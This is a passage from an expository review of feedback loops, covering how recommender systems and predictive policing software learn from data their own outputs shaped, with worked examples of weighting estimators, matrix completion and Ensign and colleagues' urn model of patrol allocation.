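Even if the campaign changed the recommender's estimates, it may not have corrected an error. Someone who sees a favourite actor give friendly advice at 2 a.m. may become more interested in that actor. The forced showing would then have increased the viewer's interest rather than revealed interest that was already there, and the recommender would be tracking the change accurately. People who stayed up later during the campaign may also have got used to doing so. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not reshape the feed across dozens of categories. But a habit of staying up later could also reshape the feed by changing the time of day they watch.

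*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,142 frequent YouTube users installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension played news videos in a hidden background tab, which added the videos to the watch history that the recommendation algorithm uses. YouTube then recommended more news, and people watched more of it, even after the extension stopped. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which had no detectable effect.

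The hidden videos could not have changed anyone's taste directly, so this is strong evidence that a recommender can turn a short intervention into a lasting change in viewing. The new entries in the watch history were false, because nobody had chosen or watched those videos, yet people watched more news. An increase in viewing after a change in recommendations therefore does not by itself show that the system has identified what people already wanted.

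*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook Watch, a video service, that separated the effect of showing unfamiliar content from the effect of training the recommender on reactions to it. The experiment divided users into four groups, according to whether about 6% of the videos they saw were exploratory, meaning from creators new to them, and whether their recommender had trained on reactions to such videos. Among people who saw no exploratory videos, training on those reactions raised engagement by 0.28%. Showing the videos without training on the reactions lowered engagement by 0.53%. Doing both did not detectably change engagement, but people formed 3.5% more strong connections with creators, meaning they engaged repeatedly with the same one.

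The extra evidence had a real benefit, but it was tiny compared with the effect of the sleep campaign. This comparison is rough because the two services and their measures differ. The platform could have used a similar design to test the mechanism much more directly, by showing reminders to two groups and keeping one group's reactions out of the recommender's training data and user profiles.

### Spillovers between the groups

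Both groups used the same recommender, so reactions from treated users may have changed what control users saw. Luo and colleagues think this spillover was limited, since only 10% of users were in the treatment group and each feed depends largely on the user's own history. They also argue that any spillover would move the control group in the same direction as the treatment group, making the measured effect smaller than the true one.

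*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of such spillovers from a test in which a large platform promoted recent content in some countries. In the other countries, people watched more recent content if their viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that data from one group changed the recommendations for the other.

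The direction of the error is less certain. In the model Brennan and colleagues use, shared data can make an effect look too large or too small, depending on which group's data are more useful to the other. If the campaign's data made control users' feeds worse, the measured effect would be too large.

Shared data can even make the worse system win a test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for simple learning algorithms. An algorithm that never experiments can perform terribly alone but very well alongside one that does, because it learns from the other's discoveries without making the failed attempts itself. A platform that tests forced showings against its usual recommender could therefore wrongly conclude that forced showings are useless. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), a three-month study on another very large short-video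 platform, split both users and videos between the groups, so that a video discovered in one group didn't benefit the other. But each recommender then has less data and fewer videos to choose from, as Brennan and colleagues point out.

### Better predictions and more sleepless nights

If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the campaign failed to reduce nighttime viewing because the recommender got better at predicting what people would watch at night. They model this as an improvement in match quality, but they assume that a better match always means more viewing. Their model cannot represent someone who enjoys the videos but would still rather have gone to sleep.

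The platform's log has the same gap. It records whether a person kept watching at 2 a.m., but not whether they were glad of it the next day, and showing them more videos does not reveal that. Planned random checks, which a later section covers, also help only if they measure the right thing. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being. Among users with no late-night activity in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, so the reminders may have worked slightly for them, but this difference could easily be chance.

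*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that included questions about how participants were doing. Participants received an incentive either to switch off personalised recommendations or to stop using the app for four weeks. Those who switched off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app later returned to their usual level of use, and their mental health was worse than the control group's.

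## Estimating preferences from a recommender's own log

Platforms can't run an experiment for every question about their users' tastes, so engineers estimate preferences mostly from logs of ordinary use. The recommender's earlier lists largely determined what those logs contain. Several methods try to infer the missing preferences, but they all rely on assumptions in place of the missing observations, and engineers can't test some of those assumptions using the log alone.

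### Filling a table from a few factors

Matrix completion estimates every cell of a table from a small, noisy selection of them. It works only if the table has structure, and the usual assumption is that a few hidden factors explain most of the table. One factor in a table of film ratings might be how frightening a film is. The model gives each film a number for this and each user a number for how much they enjoy being frightened. To estimate a rating, it multiplies the two numbers, does the same for every other factor, and adds up the products. A table's rank is the number of factors needed to reproduce it exactly, so a table with few factors has low rank.

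*Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2016) analyses Netflix ratings from 480,000 users on about 16,800 titles. A table of every user and title would have 8 billion cells, and the 100 million ratings fill about 1.2% of them. A model with 20 factors has to estimate only about 10 million numbers, so there are about ten ratings for each.

Engineers normally choose these numbers to minimise the average error on the observed ratings. But a model that fits those ratings well can still be wrong about the unobserved ones. If the recommender had shown only horror films to the horror lover from the first section, who hates romances, a model that predicts five stars for every film would fit the log perfectly.

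Schnabel and colleagues measured this kind of error on a film-rating table that they had filled in completely. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star one. They then compared two sets of predictions that were correct except for an equal number of mistakes. The first set gave five stars to some one-star films, and the second gave five stars to some four-star films. Over the whole table, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. On the revealed ratings alone, it was 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second. Testing only on the revealed ratings, as is usual, would therefore have led to choosing the first set, which recommends some one-star films.

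### Weighting the errors

Inverse probability weighting can correct this. Let *N* be the number of cells in the table. For each cell, *e* is the error of the prediction, *p* is the observation probability, and *O* is 1 if the log contains the rating and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted loss that Schnabel and colleagues use is

*L* = (1/*N*) × Σ *O* × *e*/*p*

where the sum runs over all cells, and the unobserved ones add nothing. The average value of *O* is *p*, so the expected loss is

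E[*L*] = (1/*N*) × Σ *p* × *e*/*p* = (1/*N*) × Σ *e*

This is the average error over the whole table, including the cells nobody observed. The two *p*s cancel only if the probability in the formula is the true one and above zero. The proof does not require observations to be independent. In the test with the two sets of predictions, where the probabilities were known, the weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the true errors.

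The proof applies to predictions fixed before the observations were seen. A model trained to minimise *L* also fits accidents of the sample, so its loss on the training data tends to be too low. To limit this, Schnabel and colleagues add a penalty on large factor values. They also divide each error by its observation probability, and otherwise train the model in the ordinary way. Randomly dropping overrepresented records can have the same average effect as this weighting, as the section on policing explains.

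### Tests with randomly shown items

To test such a method on real people, researchers need ratings of randomly chosen items. Two data sets have become standard for this. In Yahoo! R3, 15,400 listeners gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs they chose to rate, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. For the other, Coat, Schnabel and colleagues asked 290 online workers to search a mock shop of 300 coats for the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones.

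The researchers trained on the self-selected ratings and tested on the random ones. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

| Data set | Unweighted model | Weighted model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 1.891 | 0.989 | 48% |
| Coat | 1.202 | 1.093 | 9% |

The gains may differ partly because the team estimated the observation probabilities in different ways. For Yahoo! R3, they let the probability depend on the rating itself:

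*p*(*r*) = *p*(observed) × (share of *r*-star ratings in the log) / (share of *r*-star ratings in the whole table)

This method can handle data that are missing not at random, but the last share cannot be calculated from the log. The team estimated it from about 2,700 of the random ratings, or 5%. For Coat, they used no random ratings and predicted which coats people would look at from recorded features such as the worker's age group and the type of coat. The Coat method works only if the ratings are missing at random given those features.

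The comparison on Yahoo! R3 therefore favors the weighted model, because the random ratings provided it with information about how rare high ratings are that the unweighted model lacked. A fairer comparison would have let the unweighted model use those 2,700 ratings too, for example to shift all its predictions down. Neither data set tests a correction for a feedback loop over time, because neither follows a recommender as it retrains on reactions to its own lists.

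### Small probabilities and the doubly robust remedy

Weighting makes estimates noisy when some probabilities are small. In the sum above, a cell with error *e* contributes a variance of

*e*² × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The variance from a cell is *e*² if its probability of being observed is 0.5, and 99*e*² if the probability is 0.01. One remedy is to treat the smallest probabilities as larger than they are. If an analyst treats 0.01 as 0.05, the variance falls to about 4*e*², but such cells then get only a fifth of the influence they should have. Schnabel and colleagues show that this tradeoff can be worthwhile. Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which often reduces the noise and adds only a small bias.

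Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a second model, which guesses the error in every cell, observed or not. Li (2026), in *PUID*, gives the standard formula. With *ê* for the guessed error and *p̂* for the estimated observation probability, each cell contributes

*ê* + *O* × (*e* − *ê*)/*p̂*

The estimate starts from the guess and uses the observed cells to correct it. If the probabilities are right, the corrections average out to *e* − *ê*, so the corrected estimate equals *e* on average, however bad the guess was. Wrong probabilities don't bias the result if the guess is right, because there is nothing to correct. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right.

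Good guesses also reduce the variance, because the large weights multiply only the difference between *e* and *ê*. If the true error is 1 and the guess is 0.8, the variance is 25 times smaller than with weighting alone.

If both models are wrong, the bias in a cell is

(*e* − *ê*) × (*p*/*p̂* − 1)

The errors in the guess and the estimated probability multiply, so when both are small, the bias is smaller still. With the same guess and a true probability 50% higher than the estimate, the bias is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for weighting alone. But the model that makes the guesses learns from the same selected data, so it may be least accurate for the kinds of items that people rarely saw, whose probabilities are also the hardest to estimate.

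### Causes that the log does not record

Neither method works if something unrecorded affects both whether people rate an item and what they think of it. This is called hidden confounding, and Li gives a user's salary as an example.

Suppose half the users of a travel site are well paid, and the site does not know which half. Well-paid users have a 0.5 chance of booking and rating a certain luxury hotel, and would give it five stars. The others have a 0.1 chance and would give it two. The true average is 3.5 stars. For every 100 users, the site expects 25 five-star ratings and 5 two-star ones. The overall observation probability is 0.3, and an analyst who doesn't know the salaries can estimate that number perfectly. Dividing each rating by 0.3 then gives

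(25 × 5 + 5 × 2)/0.3 = 450 stars per 100 users, or an average of 4.5.

A doubly robust estimate has the same problem unless its guesses about people who never booked happen to be right, and the log contains no data to check those guesses against.

Most recent work takes one of two approaches. Some methods add a small set of ratings for randomly shown items, which costs money and temporarily gives users worse recommendations. Others assume a limit on how far the true probabilities can be from the estimated ones, and train a model to do as well as possible in the worst case within that limit. In the hotel example, an analyst might assume that every user's chance of rating lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The 25 five-star ratings could then represent 50 to 90 users, so the average could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.7 stars.

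Earlier versions of the second approach used one limit for all users and items. Li sets a separate limit for each user-item pair and reports that this predicts better than existing methods on three real data sets. The method assumes that hidden causes matter little where recorded features already predict well which items a user interacts with. This is plausible for a user with a detailed profile, but we can't confirm it from the log. For example, recorded features may explain most of a person's bookings, while unrecorded income explains the rest.

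### Correcting for repeated retraining

A recommender's own choices don't have to create hidden confounding, because the platform can record everything the system used to make them. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) base a correction on this in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*.

They draw the loop as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. At every step, the recommendations affect which ratings come in, and users' true preferences affect the ratings. The system estimates people's preferences from the ratings and recommendations so far, then uses these estimates to choose the next recommendations. In this graph, past ratings influence today's recommendations only through the system's latest estimates. Among cases with the same estimates, chance alone decides which items the system recommended.

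The correction therefore weights each rating by one divided by the probability that the system would recommend that item, given its estimates at the previous step. The platform's own software used this probability to draw the recommendation, so the platform doesn't need to infer it from behaviour.

Dependence in the data would not by itself ruin the ordinary fit, though Krauth and colleagues call the fit biased because it treats dependent data as independent. If the system chooses items using only recorded data, and users rate whatever it shows, the ratings are missing at random. With a correct model and enough data on every user and item, the fit then needs no correction for how the system selected items. But real models are approximations, and without weights they fit best for the kinds of items the system showed most.

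Another problem arises if the system never recommends the same item to a user twice. Once someone has seen a film, the probability of recommending it to them is zero at every later step, so the weight would be infinite. Krauth and colleagues fill these gaps with ratings from other steps. If a user rated a film in March, they also use that rating in place of the ones the user would have given in April and May.

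In the simplest case, the system shows one user–item pair at each step. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *t* the number of steps so far, *s* the step at which a pair appeared and *p* its probability at that step. Up to a constant factor, its weight is

*w* = [(*t* − *s*) + (*N* − *t*)/((*N* − *s* + 1) × *p*)] / (*N* − *s*)

The term *t* − *s* is the borrowing, which credits the pair for the steps at which it could no longer appear. The other term is inverse probability weighting, adjusted for the shrinking number of pairs left to show. If the system chooses at random, every weight is 1.

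Suppose there are ten pairs, and one is selected at step 4 from the seven that are left. If its selection probability was 0.5, its weight is 0.29. If the probability was 0.05, the weight is 2.86. After step 9, when only one pair is still unobserved, those weights become 0.88 and 1.31. The weights approach 1 as more pairs are observed, because there is less selection to correct.

The method needs three assumptions. Showing one item must not change how people rate the others shown at the same step. A user's opinion of an item must stay the same over time, unless the model describes how tastes change. Every user-item pair must have had a chance of appearing at some step. The causal graph leaves out other ways in which people find items, such as searching or hearing about them from friends.

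Krauth and colleagues tested the correction in simulations, including one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items in which each user rated 20 items for training. The mean squared error on randomly chosen items was 2.001 without a correction, 1.990 with weights based on popularity, 1.896 with the best earlier method, and 1.818 with the new one, which is 9% lower than without a correction.

Conditions in that simulation were favorable to weighting. After the first step, each of a user's 100 top-ranked items was only ten times as likely to appear as each of the other 900. Nearly half of all recommendations therefore came from outside the top 100, which is probably far more exploration than most real services would accept.

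The effects on homogenisation varied. In a simulation based on real film ratings, the feedback loop made people's recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced this. In one based on the design by Chaney and colleagues, recommendations were more alike with the correction than without it. Training on randomly chosen items, which involves no feedback, also made them more alike than the uncorrected loop did. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes make recommendations less alike, and that the type of model and the amount of data may matter more than feedback does.

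### What a fixed top-ten list leaves out

Weighting corrects nothing if a service always shows the ten items with the highest scores. Given the scores, those ten items have a probability of 1 of being shown, and all others have a probability of 0. Every weight in the log is therefore 1, and the items that weren't shown add nothing to the estimate. Retraining may bring new items into the top ten, but items that never reach it have a probability of 0 at every step.

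An analyst who doesn't know how the service makes its lists can easily miss that the eleventh item never had a chance of being shown. A statistical model fitted to the log might give that item a 0.3 probability of being shown because it resembles items on the list, and the resulting weights would look reasonable.

The assumption of low rank can fill some of these gaps. Take two users and two films:

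| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | Never shown |

If a single factor explains the table, the second row must be a multiple of the first, so Ben would give film B four stars. This calculation doesn't use observation probabilities. But if there are two factors, any rating fits, and we can't tell from the three observed ratings which assumption is right.

*Causal Matrix Completion* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a method for large tables. To estimate a user's rating of a film, the method finds other people who have rated it, and a set of other films that they and the user have all rated. It then finds the combination of these people's ratings that best reproduces the user's own. Suppose Ana rates three such films 5, 1 and 4, Ben rates them 1, 5 and 4, and Cleo rates them 3, 3 and 4, which is the average of Ana's and Ben's ratings. If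 Ana gives a new film 4 and Ben gives it 2, the estimate for Cleo is again the average, 3.

This method drops two assumptions common in earlier work on ratings missing not at random: that every rating has a nonzero chance of being observed, and that observing one rating doesn't change the chance of observing another. The second assumption fails when, for example, watching the first film in a series leads someone to watch the second. Unrecorded tastes can also determine what people watch, so a user who hates horror may never rate a horror film.

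The method requires three conditions. The table must have low rank. The user's tastes must be a combination of those of the people who did rate the film. And once the hidden factors are fixed, whether someone rates a film must not depend on the random part of their opinion. The last condition fails if people rate a film only when it surprises them. The second is hard to check. If none of the films that everyone rated is gory, we can't learn from them how Cleo reacts to gore, and the estimate for a gory film may be far off. The method can't estimate anyone's opinion of a film that nobody has seen.

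Agarwal and colleagues simulated 80 users and 80 items. Every user rated 30 core items and, beyond those, only items in their favourite genre, so the probability that a user rated a given item was either 0 or 1. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. The new method had a root mean squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the best of the other methods and 0.49 for a standard factorisation, with or without weights. In an easier setting where all the probabilities were above zero, some existing methods did slightly better.

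The harder simulation suited the method well because the ratings contained no noise and every non-core item was a mixture of the core items. On a real table of cigarette sales in 38 US states, with some entries hidden, the method's error was 10.3 packs per person, compared with 14.9 for the next best method.

### Inferring the recommender's influence without exposure logs

Many public data sets contain ratings but no record of what the service recommended. Sinha and colleagues try to separate people's own tastes from the recommender's influence using only one snapshot of the ratings. They call this deconvolution, the term for undoing a process that mixed a signal with its own echoes.

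They treat the observed table as the sum of true ratings and ratings that recommendations produced. In their model, the recommender finds items similar to those a user has already rated. Users accept some of these recommendations, which changes the table and leads to further recommendations. With suitable scaling, this process keeps the patterns in the table and changes only their strength. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, a standard quantity in matrix algebra. If a pattern's true strength is *σ*, its observed strength is

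*σ*(obs) = *σ* / (1 − *α* × *σ*²)

where *α*, between 0 and 1, represents how readily users accept recommendations. With *α* = 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 grows to 0.67, and one of strength 0.8 grows to 2.22. The loop therefore exaggerates tastes that were already common. Solving the equation for *σ* recovers the true strength:

*σ* = −1/(2*α* × *σ*(obs)) + √(1/(4*α*² × *σ*(obs)²) + 1/*α*)

Sinha and colleagues then compare the observed ratings with the recovered ones and calculate the share that the recommender seems to have affected. This share was about 4% to 5% for two collections of joke ratings from a site without a recommender, 27% for Netflix, and 28% to 38% for three versions of MovieLens, a film-rating data set. In a music experiment, it was 15% when people could see how often others had downloaded each song and 11% when they could not. The first season seemed more affected than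 the second for 31 of 40 television shows on Netflix. This makes sense because people who have watched the first season hardly need a recommendation for the next.

These results are encouraging, but they don't validate the individual estimates. The data sets also differ in subject, size and how much of the table is filled. Ratings of wine and beer scored higher than ratings of food, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that common standards for judging alcohol may explain this. If so, the method can misattribute agreement between people to the influence of a recommender. This can happen because, under the formula, a pattern with an observed strength of 2.22 could be a true pattern of 0.8 that recommendations amplified, or a true pattern of 2.22 without any recommender. The snapshot alone can't distinguish them, so the answer depends on the choice of *α*, which the researchers set to 1 for all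 the real data.

Deconvolution also differs from weighting in that it is meant to remove the recommender's influence from the filled cells, while weighting uses the filled cells to estimate the blank ones.

### Choices between recommended items

A complete record of what each user was shown can still mislead an analyst who ignores which items appeared together. A user who skips a good film may have chosen a better one next to it. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) call this effect competition and distinguish it from overexposure, which occurs when a system shows some items more often than others. Weighting by the chance of exposure addresses overexposure but does not correct for competition.

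Choice models deal with competition by predicting which item a user picks from a given list. In the most common one, the multinomial logit model, an item with utility *V* has a probability of

exp(*V*) / (sum of exp(*V*) over all items on the list)

In the multinomial logit model, two items with utilities of 3 and 1 have choice probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. Adding an item with a utility of 2 lowers these to 66.5% and 9.0%, but the ratio between them stays the same. In the exponomial model, the weaker item loses a larger fraction of its probability than the stronger one. From the same starting values, the probabilities fall to 70.2% and 5.3%.

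The choice of model therefore affects what an analyst concludes about people's tastes. If users follow the exponomial model but the analyst applies the logit formula to the list of three, the estimated gap between the first two items is about 2.6 instead of 2. The weaker item looks worse than it is because of what appeared beside it.

Krause and Oosterhuis developed a method that learns both users' preferences and the form of the choice model from the data. On synthetic data, existing choice models inferred preferences accurately only when their assumptions matched the simulated users' behaviour. The new method did well across different kinds of behaviour and was less affected by exposure bias. It still assumes that the random parts of different items' appeal are independent, so it can't represent two thrillers that compete mainly with each other. It also needs logs that record the items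 people did not choose, which some newer public data sets include but many older ones lack.

### Test data that favour the old recommender

These methods aim to produce better models, but engineers may not recognise a better model if they test it on the old log. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) show in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* how much a few heavily exposed items can affect the result. They score models with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the items a user liked nearer the top of the list.

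On a log of film ratings, a model called BPR had a higher nDCG score than one called WMF, 0.373 to 0.369. The researchers then split the test ratings by how likely each film was to have been shown to users, which they estimated from its popularity. WMF scored higher on 99% of the ratings, 0.350 to 0.339. BPR scored higher on the remaining 1%, 0.695 to 0.418, but those ratings covered only four of the 3,449 films. These four films determined the overall result because nDCG gives so much weight to hits near the top of the ranking.

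In a similar case, Yahoo! R3 can be used to check a ranking of two models from the log against their results on randomly chosen songs. On the log, BPR scored 0.270 and a standard matrix factorisation scored 0.266, a lead that came from five of the 1,000 songs. On the randomly chosen songs, the order reversed by a similarly small margin, with BPR at 0.169 and matrix factorisation at 0.172.

Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but the name doesn't quite fit. In the classic example they cite, one treatment is better for both small and large kidney stones, yet looks worse when the groups are combined. Here, each model does better in one group, so the overall result depends on how much weight the most exposed items get.

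The researchers also ranked 104 models on the logs and compared that ranking with the one from the random-exposure tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| How the log was used | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on logged ratings | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.64 | 0.23 |
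| Separate scores for more and less exposed items, then averaged | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Less exposed items only | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Most exposed items only | 0.34 | −0.21 |

A tau of 0.62 means the log and the random test rank about 81% of model pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.20 means they do so for about 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Splitting the items into groups helped more than weighting each rating, which produced small gains that were not statistically significant.

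Leaving out the most exposed items worked best in this comparison, but not in every case. On Yahoo! R3, it reduced the agreement from 0.60 to 0.41 when the score counted only the top five places.

The disappointing result for weighting may partly reflect poor estimates of the probabilities. Jadidinejad and colleagues had no record of what the original services showed, so they estimated each item's probability from its popularity and used the same estimate for all users. But a song may be popular because the system promoted it or because people like it, and in the second case a low weight penalises models for correctly predicting their tastes. The experiment shows that logs favour models that do well on popular items, but for the same reason it can't show how closely the best-scoring models resembled the systems that produced the logs.

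## Predictive policing and the areas police are sent to

A crime gets into police records only if someone reports it or an officer notices it, and officers mostly notice crimes in the places they patrol. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will happen next, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. A patrol resembles exposure in a recommender because many of an area's crimes stay unrecorded without it.

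One of the best-known systems, PredPol, adapted its formula from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in an area at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θ* × *ω* × exp(−*ω* × (*t* − *s*))

where *μ* is the area's long-term background rate and the sum runs over earlier recorded crimes, each at its own time *s*. Every recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on *θ*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula contains no information about residents, but it also has no term for how many officers were there to record the crimes.

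### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. For a comparison that did not rely on police data, they estimated drug use by combining a national survey with an artificial population matching the city's residents. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

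For each day of 2011, the algorithm mostly chose target areas that the arrest records already overrepresented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in its data. Its forecasts did not affect the records, so this part of the study contains no feedback loop.

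To add the feedback loop to their simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The forecasts then placed more and more of the crime in the targeted areas. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, points out that this result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates being accurate. It does depend on the assumed 20% increase, which was bound to shift the forecasts in this direction because the algorithm predicts more crime wherever it receives more records. The simulation shows that nothing in the algorithm prevents the loop, but it can't show how strong the loop is on real patrols.

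### An urn with two colours

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used an urn model, a standard device in probability theory, to work out what such a loop does in the long run.

In a simple model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime records, and the share of red balls is the chance of a patrol in A. Nobody records anything in the area the officer does not visit.

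Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Days without a discovery change nothing, so only the added balls matter. The chance that the first three are red, red and black, in that order, is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The other two orders have the same probability, because they multiply the same numerators and denominators in a different sequence, so the chance of two red balls among the first three is 3/12, or one in four. The chances of zero, one and three red balls are also one in four each. In general, after *n* discoveries, every number of red balls from 0 to *n* is equally likely.

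The share of red balls settles because each new ball matters less as the urn fills, but it can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. One department might end up sending 20% of its patrols to A and another 85%, even though crime is equally common in both areas. With other starting numbers, the long-run share follows a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has the starting share as its average. More starting balls make the outcome less random, but they keep it near the starting share, whether or not that matches the true split of crime. An officer who chose areas by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the crime rates were equal.

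Now let the chance of finding a crime be 10% per visit in A and 11% in B. If the urn holds *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the odds that the next added ball is black are

(*b* × 0.11)/(*a* × 0.10) = 1.1 × *b*/*a*

The new balls always include, on average, a higher share of black balls than the urn already holds. The black share of the urn therefore drifts upwards and can settle only at 100%. Eventually all patrols go to B, an outcome called lock-in, although the correct split would be 47.6% for A and 52.4% for B.

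Lock-in can be extremely slow when the rates are this close. If random fluctuations average out, the ratio of black to red balls doubles only after the number of red balls has grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰). With ten balls of each colour at the start and one visit a day, it would take roughly 800 years for B to get twice as many patrols as A. The theorem describes the long-run limit, and a police department would replace its software long before the process got there.

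### Two neighbourhoods

The loop works faster with larger differences in crime and a system that forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both, using Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They took the two regions with the most recorded drug incidents and started the urn with one ball for each past incident, 609 for the busiest region and 379 for the next. The estimated rates of drug crime were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busiest region should get

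3.69/(3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7% of patrols.

Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending all patrols to the busiest region. The same happened when that region was paired with a randomly chosen one that had only seven past incidents, although the busiest region's correct share of patrols was 61.0%.

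Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting, but forgetting makes the busiest region's share grow faster. It keeps the urn small, so each new discovery changes the mix more. By a rough calculation from the same numbers, the share would be about 94% after 1,000 days with forgetting and about 70% without it.

### Adding residents' reports

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues distinguish these reported incidents from discovered incidents, which officers find themselves. The researchers give both kinds equal weight and assume both match the true crime rates.

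Let *x* be the busiest region's share of the balls. On an average day, that region gains 0.5 × 3.69 from reports and *x* × 0.5 × 3.69 from discoveries. The other region gains 0.5 × 2.82 from reports and (1 − *x*) × 0.5 × 2.82 from discoveries. The mix stops changing when the busiest region's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones, which leads to the quadratic

0.435*x*² + 2.82*x* − 1.845 = 0

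Its roots are −7.08 and 0.599. Only the positive root can be a share, so the busiest region ends up with about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct 56.7% than the 100% it reaches using discoveries alone.

Reports help because they keep arriving from the region that gets fewer patrols, so its record keeps growing. But discoveries still depend on where patrols go. Suppose the region with more crime already received the correct 56.7% of patrols. It would also produce 56.7% of reports, but 63.1% of discoveries, because its higher crime rate would count twice, once directly and once through the extra patrols. The combined record would therefore push its share of patrols up until it settled at 60%. If reports had only a tenth of the weight, the share would settle at about 78%.

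If the two regions had equal crime rates, reports would remove the error completely. One region would then get more patrols only because of the starting balls or chance, and a steady flow of balanced reports would eventually outweigh both.

### Dropping records from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues' repair adds one step. When the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball and add a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If *x* is the share of red balls, the daily chance of adding a red ball is now

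*x* × (crime rate in A) × (1 − *x*)

and the chance of adding a black ball is

(1 − *x*) × (crime rate in B) × *x*

Both expressions contain *x* × (1 − *x*), so new balls are added in proportion to the true crime rates, whatever the current mix. In the Oakland example, the share moves to 56.7%.

In practice, the repair drops a larger share of discovered incidents from areas that are patrolled more often. Suppose two areas, A and B, have the same crime rate, and an officer who finds one crime a day spends 90 days in A and ten in B. The repair drops 90% of the 90 records from A and 10% of the ten from B, which leaves nine from each.

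This repair is closely related to the inverse probability weighting described earlier for recommenders. Weighting would count each crime from A 1/0.9 times and each crime from B 1/0.1 times, a ratio of one to nine. The repair keeps each record from A with probability 0.1 and each record from B with probability 0.9, which is the same ratio. Weighting wastes less information because it uses all the records, while the repair discards 82 out of 100 in the example. But a department can use the repair with software it cannot modify, by filtering the records before they go in.

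Reports need no such filtering in this model because they already arrive in the true ratio. Ensign and colleagues also give reports from the unpatrolled area more weight than those from the patrolled area.

Ensign and colleagues then tried the repair on PredPol's algorithm, using the same Oakland regions. The algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and each day a coin toss weighted by its forecasts decided which region got the patrol. They ran each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the repair, the patrol shares did not climb steadily to 100% as they had in the urn model. They varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct value, even when the data included many reports. With the repair, they fluctuated around the correct value.

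### What the urn leaves out

The repair requires a known chance of a patrol for each area, and that chance must be above zero. A weighted coin toss guarantees this, but real departments rarely use one. In the large US jurisdiction that Jabri (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*, PredPol marked the 24 boxes (each 500 feet by 500 feet) with the highest forecasts in each district for every shift. Given the forecasts, a box's chance of being marked was either 1 or 0. Using these values as the chances of a patrol would mean dropping every incident from the marked boxes. Officers also find crimes elsewhere, so the true chances are less extreme, but someone would have to estimate them.

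Ensign and colleagues also assume that reports and discoveries track true crime, and they acknowledge that the repair may fail if they don't. If the share of crimes that residents reported were half as large in the less busy Oakland region as in the busier one, a system using only reports would send 72% of patrols to the busier one. That error is larger than the one the loop caused in the mixed example, and it involves no feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots regardless of how much crime they had.

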